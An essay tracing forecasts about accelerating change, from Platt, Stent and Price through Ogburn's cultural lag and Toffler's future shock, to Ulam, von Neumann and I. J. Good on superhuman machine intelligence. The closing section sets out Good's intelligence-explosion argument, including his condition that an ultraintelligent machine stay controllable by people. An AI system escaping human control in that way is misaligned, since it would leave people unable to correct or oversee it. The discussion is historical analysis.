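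Particle accelerators of the late 1920s gave particles about 500,000 electron-volts. By 1965 physicists were building one for 50 billion, an increase by a factor of 100,000 in 35 years, or tenfold every seven years. Platt doubted that the next 35 years could bring another such increase, because of the cost. Physicists had plans for a machine of 200 billion electron-volts and talked of one of 1,000 billion. He thought the larger one might take thousands of physicists and engineers ten years and require several countries to pay for it.

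Whether he was right depends on how one measures energy. In his day a beam usually struck a stationary target, which wastes most of the energy in pushing the debris forward. Later machines collided two beams head-on. Physicists therefore often chart the energy that a single beam would need to produce an equally energetic collision with a stationary proton. *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) explains this measure. The table gives both this equivalent energy and the actual energy, in billions of electron-volts.

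| Machine | Energy of each beam | Equivalent against a stationary proton |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction in 1965 | 50 | 50 |
| Tevatron, United States, 1987 | 900 | 1.7 million |
| Large Hadron Collider, Europe, 2022 | 6,800 | 99 million |

The Tevatron still held the record in 2000, when Platt's 35-year period ended. Beam energy had risen by a factor of only 18, but the equivalent energy had risen by a factor of about 35,000, a third of the 100,000 he had given. The United States had also built the Tevatron alone, and fairly cheaply, by putting superconducting magnets in the tunnel of the 200-billion-volt machine.

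Since then the growth has slowed on either measure. The equivalent energy rose 57-fold between 1987 and 2022, or tenfold about every 20 years. Cost was a large part of the reason. In 1993 Congress cancelled a collider in Texas, designed to reach 20,000 billion electron-volts in each beam, after spending about two billion dollars on it. AI Impacts treated accelerator energies as one exponential trend and found no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, but its test was for sudden leaps and would not detect a slowdown.

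Platt was most confident about travel speed, where he said the acceleration "is finished". Steam locomotives had overtaken the fastest animals about a hundred years earlier, commercial jets flew at 600 miles an hour, and a craft travelling at around 17,000 is in orbit. Planned airliners would fly at 2,000 miles an hour, but he did not think that reaching the far side of the world in six hours instead of a little under a day would change much.

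The claim that travel speeds would level off has largely held. Concorde carried passengers at about 1,350 miles an hour from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Ordinary jets fly no faster than they did in 1965. The crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 24,800 miles an hour in 1969, and nobody has gone much faster. Air travel still grew, from about 300 million passengers in 1970 to some 4.5 billion in 2019.

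Platt wrote that once people could send sight and sound around the world within two seconds, little remained to be done in communications except to extend the networks. He was right about the delay, but extending the networks turned out to be most of the change. Early Bird, the commercial satellite launched in 1965, could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel, so only broadcasters could use it to send moving pictures across the Atlantic, which anyone with a phone can do now. History News Network's *The Golden Quarter*, an essay that questions whether progress is accelerating at all, acknowledges that the internet went in twenty years from "a creaky machine for geeks" to something people cannot imagine living without.

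**Weapons.** Bombs had grown from the equivalent of 20 tons of TNT in the early 1940s to 20 million tons after 1953, a factor of a million in about a decade. Platt wrote that the largest were now equivalent to about 100 million tons, already too big to be the most efficient way to destroy targets on the ground. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, released the equivalent of about 50 million tons, and the nuclear powers have since moved to smaller warheads.

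He also expected the danger to reach a limit, since people would either fight a nuclear war or agree on controls. He reported estimates that the human race had even odds of destroying itself within 10 to 20 years if the crises continued, but conceded that nobody could test such a number. At those odds, the chance of surviving the next sixty years was between one in 64 and one in eight. People survived and negotiated treaties, but the weapons and the danger remain. People may have survived because they reduced the danger, because they were lucky, or because the estimates were too high.

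Platt estimated that computers had improved about a millionfold in twenty years. He knew a student who had spent two years on a calculation that an electronic computer did five years later in 14 minutes. Designers told him that a further improvement of 10 or 100 times was in sight, but they did not seem to expect anything like the earlier gain in the next twenty years. Signals cannot travel between the parts of a machine faster than light, and he thought computers were close to that limit.

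He was not far wrong about raw speed for the period he named. The fastest computer of 1964 could do about three million operations a second, and the fastest of 1985 about 600 times as many. But speeds kept rising, and the fastest machine of 2025 was around 600 billion times as fast as the one of 1964. The clock speed of single processors stalled in the mid-2000s, mostly because of heat, and engineers responded by running more processors side by side.

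His larger mistake was about daily life. He wrote that computers were already part of advanced science, business and government, and he doubted that even far more powerful ones would change people's lives as much again. He included machines that recognise patterns and learn, which he thought were probably coming soon. In 1965 hardly anyone had used a computer. Most people in rich countries now carry one everywhere and use it to shop, find their way, talk to friends and, increasingly, get answers from machine-learning programs.

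Platt had made almost the same argument about travel, correctly. He could not imagine a further improvement that would matter as much as the last one. For travel he also had a physical reason, since the Earth is only 25,000 miles around and nobody needs to go farther than halfway. The usefulness of computing has no comparable limit. His limit on signal speed applied to a single machine and did not restrict how many machines people would own or what they would do with them.

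### Stent's golden age

Stent, who taught molecular biology at Berkeley, argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that his own science had passed its heroic period and that progress in general would soon do the same. Caltech's magazine printed reviews of the book by the chemist Dickerson and the biologist Delbruck side by side, and the two reviews together set out the argument.

On this view, progress had been accelerating for thousands of years, but until about two centuries ago it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Stent added that this was why the ancients believed in a lost golden age. The changes they did notice were mostly plagues, wars and disasters, so things seemed to be getting worse. He also credited Henry Adams with noticing the exponential rise in the rate of progress, but Engels and Morgan had both said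 that progress was geometric before Adams wrote about coal.

Adams had calculated his dates for the limit of thought from square roots, whereas Stent derived an end to progress from a second feedback that works against the first. He thought that people who grow up in insecurity strive to control the world around them, and he called them "Faustian man", a name he took from the German writer Oswald Spengler. Their success makes life more secure, and secure parents raise children with less of this drive. Stent dated the decline from the nineteenth century, when industry and liberal democracy began to protect ordinary citizens, and saw the beats and hippies of Berkeley as its latest stage. He expected that if people avoided war, they would come to live somewhat as he imagined the Polynesians had, free from toil and without much ambition, while a few remaining Faustians kept the economy running.

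Discover's *The Final Frontier* draws an odd corollary from Adams's principle. If knowledge breeds knowledge and science has limits, science might be moving at top speed just before it reaches them. Rapid progress would then be no evidence that the end is far away. This is correct for growth that stops abruptly at a limit, but not for an S-curve. At 90 per cent of a logistic curve's ceiling, the yearly gain has already fallen to about a third of its peak. If Price's curve is the right one, scientists should get plenty of warning that the limits are near.

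Stent had separate reasons for thinking that each science was near its end. Chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left. Physics had no natural end, but its experiments were becoming too expensive and its aims too obscure. Mathematics was open-ended too, but the human brain might not be equal to what remained. Dickerson complains that Stent is inconsistent, because some sciences stop when their subject is finite and others when it is infinite. These claims are not really inconsistent, since one field can finish its work while another runs out of money. But Stent was wrong about biology. Within eight years of the book, biologists had learned to cut and join DNA and to read its sequence, which opened up problems that nobody in 1969 could have worked on.

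Dickerson's main objection uses the example of the Middle East around 9000 BCE, when people there took up farming. He imagines a scholar of hunting who complains that the new farmers pen their prey and scatter seed, and that the will to hunt is dying out. The scholar would have been right about hunting. But instead of making people idle, the surplus food freed some of them to become full-time craftsmen, and writing and cities followed. Dickerson adds that a farmer who measured progress by the number of new species tamed would have seen it stop quite early, after the sheep, goat, cow and a few dozen others. This partly supports Stent, because progress of a given kind does level off, but it counts against his belief that nothing else would take over.

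The record since 1969 does not show rich societies losing interest in research. In 1970 South Korea was poor and spent less than half a per cent of its national product on research. It is now rich and spends about 5 per cent. Stent attributed this loss of interest to the way parents raise children, so he could have answered that it takes several generations, but he had expected progress to reach its limit within a few decades.

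Salon (1996) reports that reading Stent prompted the science writer John Horgan to write *The End of Science*. In *A Talk by John Horgan*, Horgan attacks the usual reply, that people a hundred years ago also thought science was finished. He says that modern science is only a few centuries old and that its fast growth so far does not guarantee that it will continue. That is fair, but it does not make an early end more likely. Vinge pointed out in 1993 that Stent himself had said the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be enough to upset his projections.

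### New curves for old

Particle accelerators also provide the standard objection to this view. Each type of machine improved exponentially and then reached a ceiling, but physicists replaced it with another type, and the best performance across all types kept rising. Ekers puts the increase at ten billion times in 60 years, which matches the factor of ten every six years that beamjockey quotes for the same chart in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*. Radio astronomers did something similar in the 1980s, when they moved from huge single dishes to arrays of smaller ones. The sensitivity of their telescopes rose about 100,000 times between 1940 and 2009. A ceiling on one technology is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on overall progress, as long as another technology can replace it.

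Price was aware of this. He thought that growth near a ceiling might swing wildly, die out, or begin again from a new floor after a reorganisation. He called the last of these escalation, and gave the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages as an example. Hart's law of cultural acceleration had relied on repeated escalation.

People can easily overestimate how often new technology arrives in time to sustain exponential growth. Ekers infers, with a warning that he is simplifying, that fields which failed to keep up exponential growth have died out, so the fields still active must all be growing exponentially. Anyone who surveys only the active fields will therefore miss failures such as airships and find that new technology always arrived in time.

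Price and Platt also replied, more strongly, that technologies share certain limits. A new kind of accelerator has to compete with telescopes, hospitals and armies for the same money. Ekers describes how scientists escaped one limit after another by finding a larger payer, moving from the single researcher to the institute, the nation and then a group of nations. No larger payer remains after that. People and their attention are also limited. Price found that scientists coped with a literature too large to read by forming "invisible colleges", groups of about a hundred who exchange their work directly. He also estimated that in a country with a million publishing scientists, a thousand of them would produce half the papers. Much of the growth in the total could then add little that anyone uses.

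New technology can relax even these limits by making research cheaper. *The Debate Between "Big Science" and "Small Science"* gives the example of gene sequencing, which once took a laboratory full of people several years and which machines later did automatically at very little cost. But however cheap its methods become, once science takes a steady share of national product, its budget can grow only as fast as the economy. That is roughly what happened in the United States after the mid-1960s, when the budget kept growing exponentially but at a lower rate. Shared limits explain why science could not keep outgrowing everything else, but they imply a plateau only if the economy itself stops growing.

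The dispute has continued into this century. Hudson Institute's *you are not destined live quiet times* grants that the case for stagnation was strong, with diminishing returns from existing technologies and slower productivity growth, but argues that the COVID pandemic and the rise of AI have largely refuted the claim that the "Adams curve" was flattening. A surge in one field refutes the claim that no more surges would come, but showing that change is accelerating overall would require measuring it across all fields.

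### A break that ends in calm

Although Platt denied that change would keep accelerating, he too forecast a unique transformation of history. He called his generation the "hinge of history" and believed that it was living through the fastest change "in the whole evolution of the human race, either past or to come". To show how sudden this was, he pictured the two billion years of life as a chapel 200 feet high. On that scale, a million years of human existence is a one-inch block on the roof, farming is a postage stamp on the block, and science is the ink on the stamp. The transformation would be no thicker than the film of moisture on the ink.

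Platt preferred to compare the period of rapid change to the shock front of a supersonic aircraft, a thin layer of air in which pressure and temperature jump to a higher level. Behind the front they stay high, but the buffeting is over. He expected people, if they survived, to get through this period in 30 or 40 years, that is, between 1995 and 2005. They would then have far more power than their ancestors and much calmer lives, in forms of society that might last for hundreds or thousands of years. He worked out that if nearly everyone lived to about 80 and the population held steady, half of all people would be over 40 and only about a fifth would be under 15.

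Platt did not expect everything to settle down. He saw no end to the growth of knowledge, and he expected biologists eventually to redesign the human body. The second expectation is hard to reconcile with the rest of his forecast, because people who could rebuild their own eyes, hearts and perhaps brains would have at least as much reason to change their way of life as people who had just acquired cars and telephones. Platt did not explain why their way of life would stay the same.

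Salon complains that books announcing the end of an era tend to flatter readers by telling them they live in important times. An S-curve makes this easy, because change is fastest at its midpoint and some generation has to live through it. Platt could not find the midpoint from the data, because most of his fields did not yet show a ceiling. His timing was excellent for world population, whose growth rate peaked in the 1960s, but nearly all of the growth in computing was still to come.

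## The view that change outruns human adaptation

Platt expected calmer times once the pace of change fell. William Ogburn and Alvin Toffler worried about how accelerating change affects laws, customs and nerves in the meantime, much as Adams had when he wrote that the mind would need to jump. On this view, trouble starts when things change faster than people can adapt, which can happen without any quantity becoming infinite.

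In the earlier example, a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every 20 years. If people can absorb a gain of 0.14 a year, they reach their limit at year 40. If they can absorb twice as much, they reach it at year 60. If their capacity also doubles every 20 years, they never reach it. On the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, the yearly gain never exceeds 0.87, so people who can absorb that much never reach their limit. The shape of the curve therefore matters less than whether people have a limit, how high it is and whether it moves.

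### Cultural lag and the injured worker

Ogburn divided culture into material culture, which includes houses, factories, machines and other physical things, and adaptive culture, the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to them. Cultural lag is the time adaptive culture takes to catch up with a change in material culture. Ogburn allowed that adaptive culture can change first, as when a new religious belief changes how people build, but he thought most modern changes began with machines.

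His most detailed example, in 1922, was the industrial accident. When people worked with simple tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue whoever had been negligent. Machines made accidents common, but from about 1840 judges held that an employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had helped cause the accident by being careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Workmen's compensation laws later replaced these lawsuits with nearly automatic payments.

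To measure the lag, Ogburn described the old conditions and the old law and showed that they fitted each other reasonably well. He did the same for the new conditions and the new law, and showed that the old law suited the new conditions badly. He then dated the change in conditions and the change in law, and took the time between them as the lag.

Ogburn dated the change in the law to 1915, because five American states had compensation laws in force at the start of 1912 and 42 had them by the end of 1921. He had no early accident statistics, so he had to estimate when conditions had changed. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. At the 1913 death rate of roughly one per thousand a year, 3,500 of them would have died in accidents that year. Later figures showed about 30 long disabilities for every death, which implies that about 100,000 more men would have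 been unable to work for at least four weeks. Ogburn concluded that the country had needed compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, and put the lag at about half a century.

The weak point is the starting date, because it depends on how many injuries one thinks justify a new law. If the lag begins in 1884, when Germany passed a compensation law that Americans could have copied, it shrinks to 31 years. The sociologist C. Wright Mills objected in 1959 that talk of lag disguises judgments about what ought to change as statements about a sequence in time. Ogburn had partly conceded this when he wrote that existing arrangements appear to lag as soon as somebody thinks of better ones. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's long life, argues that this ambiguity was part of its appeal, because social scientists could take sides on public questions while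 appearing to measure something.

Ogburn's own list of causes also suggests that the delay had little to do with a limit on human adaptation. Many state legislatures met only every two years. More importantly, the workers who needed the change were not the people who would pay for it. Once legislators decided to act, they changed the law in most of the country within a decade.

Acceleration could still make lag a bigger problem, even if each adjustment takes no longer than before. If a major invention arrives every ten years and each takes 50 years to absorb, a society has about five unfinished adjustments at any time. If one arrives every year, it has about 50. Ogburn did not count adjustments this way, but he thought lag was mainly a modern problem because cultural changes had become so frequent. Allport notes that Ogburn turns in the last part of his book to a different question, which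 Toffler made his subject: whether culture has moved so fast that it conflicts with people's unchanging biological nature.

### Acceleration as an experience

Between Ogburn and Toffler, two historians treated acceleration as something people had lived through. The French historian Daniel Halévy's *Essai sur l'accélération de l'histoire* (1948) took up Jules Michelet's remark of 1872 that time had strangely doubled its pace. Michelet had seen two great revolutions in one ordinary lifetime, and thought they might once have been two thousand years apart. The British historian Arnold Toynbee went further and called acceleration a datum of experience, something people knew directly without needing to infer it from statistics.

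This is good evidence about how the twentieth century felt to educated Europeans who had seen two world wars and the atomic bomb, but weaker evidence about history itself. Michelet had the same feeling before the telephone existed, and under plain exponential growth every generation could have it. Age may also contribute to the feeling. Halévy was 75 when his essay appeared, and Toffler later pointed out that two years is 4 per cent of a fifty-year-old's life and 13 per cent of a fifteen-year-old's, so the world may seem to speed up for older people even if it does not.

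### Toffler's disease of change

Toffler was a journalist who had covered Congress. In a 1994 interview reposted in Afflictor's *Change Was Going To Accelerate And The Speed Of Change Could Induce Disorientation*, he recalled that the contraceptive pill, commercial jets and nearly universal television had all arrived within a few years, while politicians kept running systems they had inherited. He responded with "The Future as a Way of Life", a 1965 article in the magazine *Horizon*. According to EBSCO, he meant future shock as the equivalent in time of culture shock, the disorientation of a traveller in a strange country, though a victim of future shock, unlike the traveller, cannot go home.

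In the article, quoted in Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016), Toffler asks readers to imagine a whole society, including its "most traditional members", moved suddenly into a new world. When he reused the passage five years later, he changed "traditional" to "irrational". By then he had come to regard future shock as an illness.

In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler defined future shock as an illness, the physical and psychological distress caused by overloading the body's adaptive systems and the mind's capacity to make decisions. He wrote the book with his wife Heidi, and Air Mail's *back to the future* (2020) credits it with popularising the phrase "information overload". Slaughter (2001) attributes its success to its timing, when many people had lost their sense of a settled social order and the future no longer seemed natural. Toffler acknowledged Ogburn, who had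 described a gap between one part of society and another, but applied the idea to the gap between the pace of the environment and the pace of human response.

Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each to show how unusual the present was. People spent 650 of those lifetimes in caves. They had writing for only the last 70, and large numbers of them saw print only in the last six. Nobody used an electric motor until the last two, and most of the goods in daily use dated from the 800th, the current one. A lifetime is a sensible unit because adaptation depends on how much changes while the same person is alive. But the comparison does not show that people were near a limit, since many people born in 1900 had seen most of those goods arrive and were still coping when he wrote.

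Toffler called the driving force the "accelerative thrust". In his account, an idea produces a practical device, the device spreads, and its spread leads to new ideas. This is the accumulation thesis with the added claim that each stage of the cycle gets shorter. His best figures came from Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute. Household appliances introduced in the United States before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, and those introduced between 1939 and 1959 took eight.

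The comparison is unfair to the earlier group. Toffler published in 1970, when an appliance from 1939 had been on sale for at most 31 years and one from 1959 for at most 11. None of the later group could have matched the earlier average, even if nothing had sped up. Like Fuller, Toffler also cited the discovery of chemical elements, comparing one every three years since 1900 with one every two centuries before Gutenberg. This leaves out the nineteenth century, when discoveries came faster.

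He then described three ways in which faster change reaches the individual:

- Transience is the turnover of a person's ties to things, places, people, organisations and ideas. His examples include paper dresses and a Barbie doll that girls could trade in for a newer model.
- Novelty is the share of situations for which earlier experience is no guide.
- Diversity is the number of options, which can grow until freedom of choice becomes "overchoice".

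Toffler argued that the harm comes from the combination of transience, novelty and diversity. Transience forces people to decide quickly, while novelty makes their old habits useless, so they have to think each decision through. Diversity gives them more to think about. He proposed that everyone has an "adaptive range" of stimulation and copes badly both below and above it. He said the upper limit could be discovered, but he did not say where it was or what units it would be measured in.

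### The life-change studies

Toffler's strongest evidence was medical. Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, psychiatrists at the University of Washington, wanted to know whether change itself, welcome or not, makes people ill. They listed 43 common events and asked 394 people to rate how much readjustment each required. In the scale they published in 1967, the death of a spouse scores 100, marriage 50, moving house 20 and a vacation 13. A person's score is the sum of the values for all their recent events. People in the United States and Japan ranked the events in much the same order.

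The best test followed the crews of three American cruisers. Some 3,000 men filled in a questionnaire about recent changes in their lives before a voyage of about six months, and researchers later examined the ships' medical records. The design was good because the men reported the changes before they fell ill and shared the same food, quarters and doctors. Toffler reported that the 10 percent of men with the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent with the least.

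Rahe and his colleagues published a correlation of 0.118 between life change and illness, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that life changes account for 1.4 per cent of the variation in illness. This is compatible with Toffler's more impressive figure. If the average man reported 1.5 illnesses, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a correlation of 0.118 would mean about 1.8 illnesses for the tenth of men with the highest life-change scores and about 1.2 for the tenth with the lowest, a ratio of one and a half. Toffler compared these two groups and left out the 80 per cent of men in between, for whom the score predicted very little.

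In 1976 Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed the field in *Science* and found that correlations between life changes and illness were typically below 0.30, so life changes accounted for at most 9 per cent of the differences in illness. The psychiatrist Richard Hudgens had argued in 1974 that 29 of the scale's 43 events are often symptoms or results of illness. Changes in sleeping habits, for example, may occur because a person is already ill. Adding up the scores is also doubtful, because eight vacations then count for slightly more than the death of a spouse.

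Toffler argued that the speed of change does harm regardless of its direction. The most damaging evidence against this thesis came from studies that separated good changes from bad ones. In 1979, the sociologists Catherine Ross and John Mirowsky reported that undesirable events predicted psychological distress better than the total amount of change did. If mainly bad events do harm, the research supports the already widely accepted idea that misfortune makes people ill, rather than Toffler's thesis.

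The same problem affects his other evidence. He cited a study of 4,486 widowers whose death rate rose by about 40 per cent in the first six months after their loss, and suggested that the cause might be the many adjustments a widower has to make rather than grief. The study could not separate the two. He also described a British soldier in Burma who fell asleep under machine-gun fire, and tornado victims too dazed to act sensibly, but these people faced death as well as sudden change. In an experiment in Stockholm, women watched a different film each night, and a comedy, *Charley's Aunt*, raised their stress hormones as well as a thriller did. This shows that the body responds to excitement, but the women were not ill.

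The laboratory studies of attention are better evidence for a limit. When people must press a button each time a certain pattern of coloured blocks passes on a belt, they make more mistakes as the belt speeds up, and beyond some speed they cannot do the task at all. But they are not allowed to ignore any of the blocks, whereas people outside the laboratory ignore most of what passes them, keep to habits and leave decisions to others, as Toffler himself described at length.

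### A limit for a whole society?

Even if the medical studies were stronger, they would not show that a society has a breaking point. Illness rose somewhat with life change, but a breaking point would appear as a score above which illness suddenly increased, and Toffler did not report one. The studies also compared people living in the same country at the same time, so they cannot show whether a fast-changing country is sicker than a slow-changing one.

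Most events on the scale have no fixed connection with the pace of technological change. People married, lost spouses and quarrelled with their in-laws even in the slowest-changing societies on record. Some of the worst events, such as the death of a child, have become rarer as technology advanced. In 1900 nearly one American child in five died before the age of five, and by 1970 about one in 40 did.

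Comparing whole countries is one way to test for a limit to human adaptation, and Japan is a good case. Toffler himself reported that its output grew by 9.8 per cent a year from 1960 to 1968, about twice the average for rich countries. If rapid change made populations ill, the Japanese should have suffered more than most, but their life expectancy rose from about 68 years in 1960 to 76 in 1980. Better food and medicine could have hidden some harm, and long life does not rule out anxiety. But any physical harm was too small to prevent one of the fastest improvements in health anywhere.

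Toffler thought the United States was already suffering from future shock, and cited drug use, vandalism, mysticism, apathy and the popularity of Che Guevara as evidence. He did not compare their frequency with that in earlier periods. His list of victims makes the diagnosis almost impossible to refute. It includes people who turn violent, people who withdraw, people who want the past back and people who seize on every new idea. It also includes "the Denier", who says that young people were always rebellious and that nothing much has changed, so a critic who doubted the acceleration would count as another victim.

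### People adapt, and had done so before

The futurist Andy Hines, in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), thinks that people's "future shock absorbers" are better than Toffler expected, though he grants that one can argue it either way. Toffler gave this view some support when he wrote that people learn as children how long things should last, from a meal to a friendship, and that those who learn to expect things to end sooner are less often caught off guard. If people can learn this, the limit on adaptation can rise from one generation to the next.

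Toffler also discussed the strongest counterexample he knew, the islanders of Manus, north of New Guinea. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had described how they moved from a stone-age way of life into the twentieth century within a generation. Mead thought it was easier to adopt a whole new way of life than a few fragments of one. Toffler answered that the islanders could import a finished culture, while industrial societies had to invent theirs and would face one temporary culture after another. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens his claim about speed, because if people can absorb thousands of years of technical change in one generation when the parts fit together, then how well the parts fit matters at least as much as how fast they arrive.

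Another reply is that people had already lived through change at least as great. In 1870 nobody had a telephone, an electric light at home or a car. By 1914 all of these were on sale, aeroplanes were flying and Henry Ford was running a moving assembly line. About 25 million immigrants entered the United States in those years, so many people went through culture shock and future shock at the same time. *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (Resilience, 2020), by the futurist Andrew Curry, cites Paul Hirst and Grahame Thompson, who judged the late nineteenth century's changes more profound than those of the late twentieth. It also cites the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that the car and the washing machine changed life more than computers did.

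Doctors in that period made Toffler's diagnosis too. In *American Nervousness* (1881), the neurologist George Beard blamed a supposed epidemic of nervous exhaustion on steam power, the telegraph, the periodical press and other features of modern civilisation. If Beard was right, Americans had passed their limit and survived ninety years before Toffler warned that they were approaching it. Otherwise, Beard's readers had mistaken ordinary unhappiness for a disease caused by the pace of change, and Toffler's readers may have made the same mistake. A defender of Toffler could point out that the period ended in a world war, but blaming that war on the pace of invention would require a good deal of evidence.

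People also live at different speeds. Toffler estimated that about 70 per cent of humanity still lived by hunting or farming, much as their ancestors had, and that only 2 or 3 per cent already lived the life of the future, in places such as New York, London and Tokyo. Many of his examples come from that small group, including a professor who had moved seven times in ten years. The professor chose to move and kept the same daily routine wherever he went. A miner whose pit closes may have to move only once, but he has no choice and may lose his income and his friends at the same time. An average pace for society does not show this difference, which probably matters more to health than the number of moves.

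### Three kinds of acceleration

"Change is speeding up" can mean that machines work faster, that social arrangements don't last as long, or that people feel more hurried. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck showed that people had a sense of acceleration before they could travel faster than a horse or a ship. Christians had long expected God to shorten time before the Last Judgment, and Martin Luther took the rush of events as a sign that the end was near. By 1793 the French revolutionary Robespierre was telling citizens that they had a duty to hasten history themselves.

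Koselleck attributed the modern feeling that change outruns adaptation to a widening gap between the "space of experience" (what people have learned from the past) and the "horizon of expectation" (what they think may come). A farmer who expects his son's life to resemble his own can teach him nearly everything he needs. After the French Revolution, fewer people expected their children's lives to resemble their own. The feeling therefore predates railways and telegraphs, which later gave it a measurable basis.

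*What Is Social Acceleration?*, a chapter by the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, makes the separation systematic:

- Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production.
- The acceleration of social change is a rise in the rate at which jobs, partners, fashions and institutions replace one another. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe described its effect as a contraction of the present, because people can rely on what they know for a shorter time.
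- The acceleration of the pace of life is a rise in the number of things people do or experience per hour, usually with a feeling that time is short.

Rosa points out that faster machines should by themselves make life slower, because a passenger whose train journey takes half as long gains free time. People become more hurried only if the amount they do grows faster than the speed at which they do it. If speed doubles while the distance people travel triples, they spend 50% more time travelling. A 1975 American survey of 2,406 people suggests that such savings can disappear. Owners of washing machines spent four minutes a day more at home than people without them, and vacuum cleaners saved only a minute. The owners may have had larger families, so the survey does not prove that the machines created work, nor does it show the large savings one might expect.

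By this standard, Toffler had shown technical acceleration fairly well, despite his problem with the appliances. His evidence for faster social change was weaker, since many of his examples were new products and striking individuals, with no earlier period for comparison. He had hardly any measurements of the pace of life, and complained that psychologists and sociologists had ignored the subject. Instead he asserted the link: "Acceleration without translates into acceleration within." Rosa calls the inference from fast technology to hurried people a blatant and widespread fallacy. Toffler could have supported it by showing that people were taking on new activities that needed more time than their machines saved. This may well have been true, but then the cause of the hurry would be whatever makes people want or need to do more, and slowing the machines would not be the remedy.

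### The forecasts after fifty years

Toffler wrote that his theories did not have to be right to be useful, and he asked readers to put "probably" before every "will". Even so, several of his claims about the pace of change are specific enough to check.

| What Toffler wrote or expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| World urban population was doubling every 11 years | The next doubling took more than 25 years |
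| Output in rich countries was doubling about every 15 years, and the doubling time was shrinking | American output rose a little over fourfold from 1970 to 2024, when his rate would have given twelvefold |
| People would change homes more and more often | Nearly 20 per cent of Americans moved each year in the 1960s, and about 8 per cent in the early 2020s |
| Temporary marriages would become normal | American divorces rose from 3.5 per thousand people in 1970 to over 5 around 1980, then fell to 2.4 by 2022 |
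| Short-lived project teams ("ad-hocracy") would replace permanent hierarchies | Project teams became common, but mostly inside large companies that kept their hierarchies |

The figures for homes and marriages matter most, because Toffler proposed to measure the speed of life by the turnover of such ties. By these two measures, life in the United States has slowed down. The turnover of information has certainly risen. Someone with a smartphone sees more messages, pictures and strangers' opinions in a day than almost anyone did in 1970, and this part of the book now seems the most familiar. But people can see a great deal of news while living in the same house with the same people, and Toffler's idea of "stability zones", lasting ties that make change elsewhere bearable, may explain why many can stand it.

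Admirers have tended to defend Toffler's remedy more than his diagnosis. After he died in 2016, The New York Times' *Why We Need to Pick Up Alvin Toffler's Torch* (2016) urged readers to resume his work, and Marina Gorbis of the Institute for the Future, quoted by Boing Boing, wanted thinking about the future to become a public activity. Toffler opposed trying to halt change and wanted societies to choose which changes to speed up and which to slow down. That advice is sensible whether or not the overall pace is rising.

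Curry is more critical of the theory. He argues that Toffler's case is circular because Toffler admitted there was no absolute way to measure change, then relied on widespread agreement that it was accelerating. He also thinks Toffler mistook the growth of the post-war boom, the steep part of an S-curve, for a permanent condition. Population growth, economic growth and aircraft speeds have all slowed or levelled off since. Curry finds that environmental damage is the only large force of change still accelerating, and the index of *Future Shock* has no entry for "environment". In *The Third Wave* (1980), Toffler wrote that he was now concentrating less on acceleration and more on where change was leading.

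## The view that superhuman intelligence makes the break

Ogburn and Toffler worried that people could not keep up with their own inventions, but both assumed that people would go on doing the inventing. Between 1965 and 1993, I. J. Good, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge argued that machines would take over invention, including the invention of better machines, and that this would change history far more than a faster pace alone could. Vinge saw John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, as a forerunner, but von Neumann seems to have had a different kind of break in mind.

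### One remembered conversation

The evidence for von Neumann's singularity is a single sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir by his friend Ulam (1958), written after von Neumann's death. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that this "gives the appearance" of bringing the human race to "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on as before.

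Ulam gave no date for the conversation. He put von Neumann's previous remark in quotation marks but not this one, so "singularity" may be Ulam's own word. In the previous remark, von Neumann feared that people might one day lose interest in science and turn to "entirely different things". The next paragraph moves on to his sense of humour. Ulam wrote only of the appearance of a singularity, and he did not mention thinking machines. The omission is significant because von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata, which the memoir describes elsewhere. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written the first draft "in haste". He had time to correct it, but one should not rely heavily on the exact wording.

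The phrase "essential singularity" has a technical meaning that both men knew. A simple hyperbola goes to infinity at its end date, a point mathematicians call a pole. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it has no limit, not even infinity. If they meant the term strictly, they were describing a future that nobody could work out from the past. They may also have meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

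Von Neumann left better evidence of his own views in *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine about dangers such as nuclear weapons and changes to the climate. He wrote that the world had become "both undersized and underorganized" for its technology. The accelerating industrial revolution had reached a limit on the room available to it, though "not on technological progress as such". In a passage reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from John von Neumann’s*, he explained that the effects of technology were now as large as the Earth itself. People had absorbed earlier acceleration by spreading their activities over a wider area, and they could no longer do so.

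In von Neumann's account, acceleration itself causes the trouble, because the planet stays the same size. His view is therefore much closer to Toffler's than to Vinge's.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war, brought in the machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes up three sentences of a long paper about memory and meaning, and it runs as follows:

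1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

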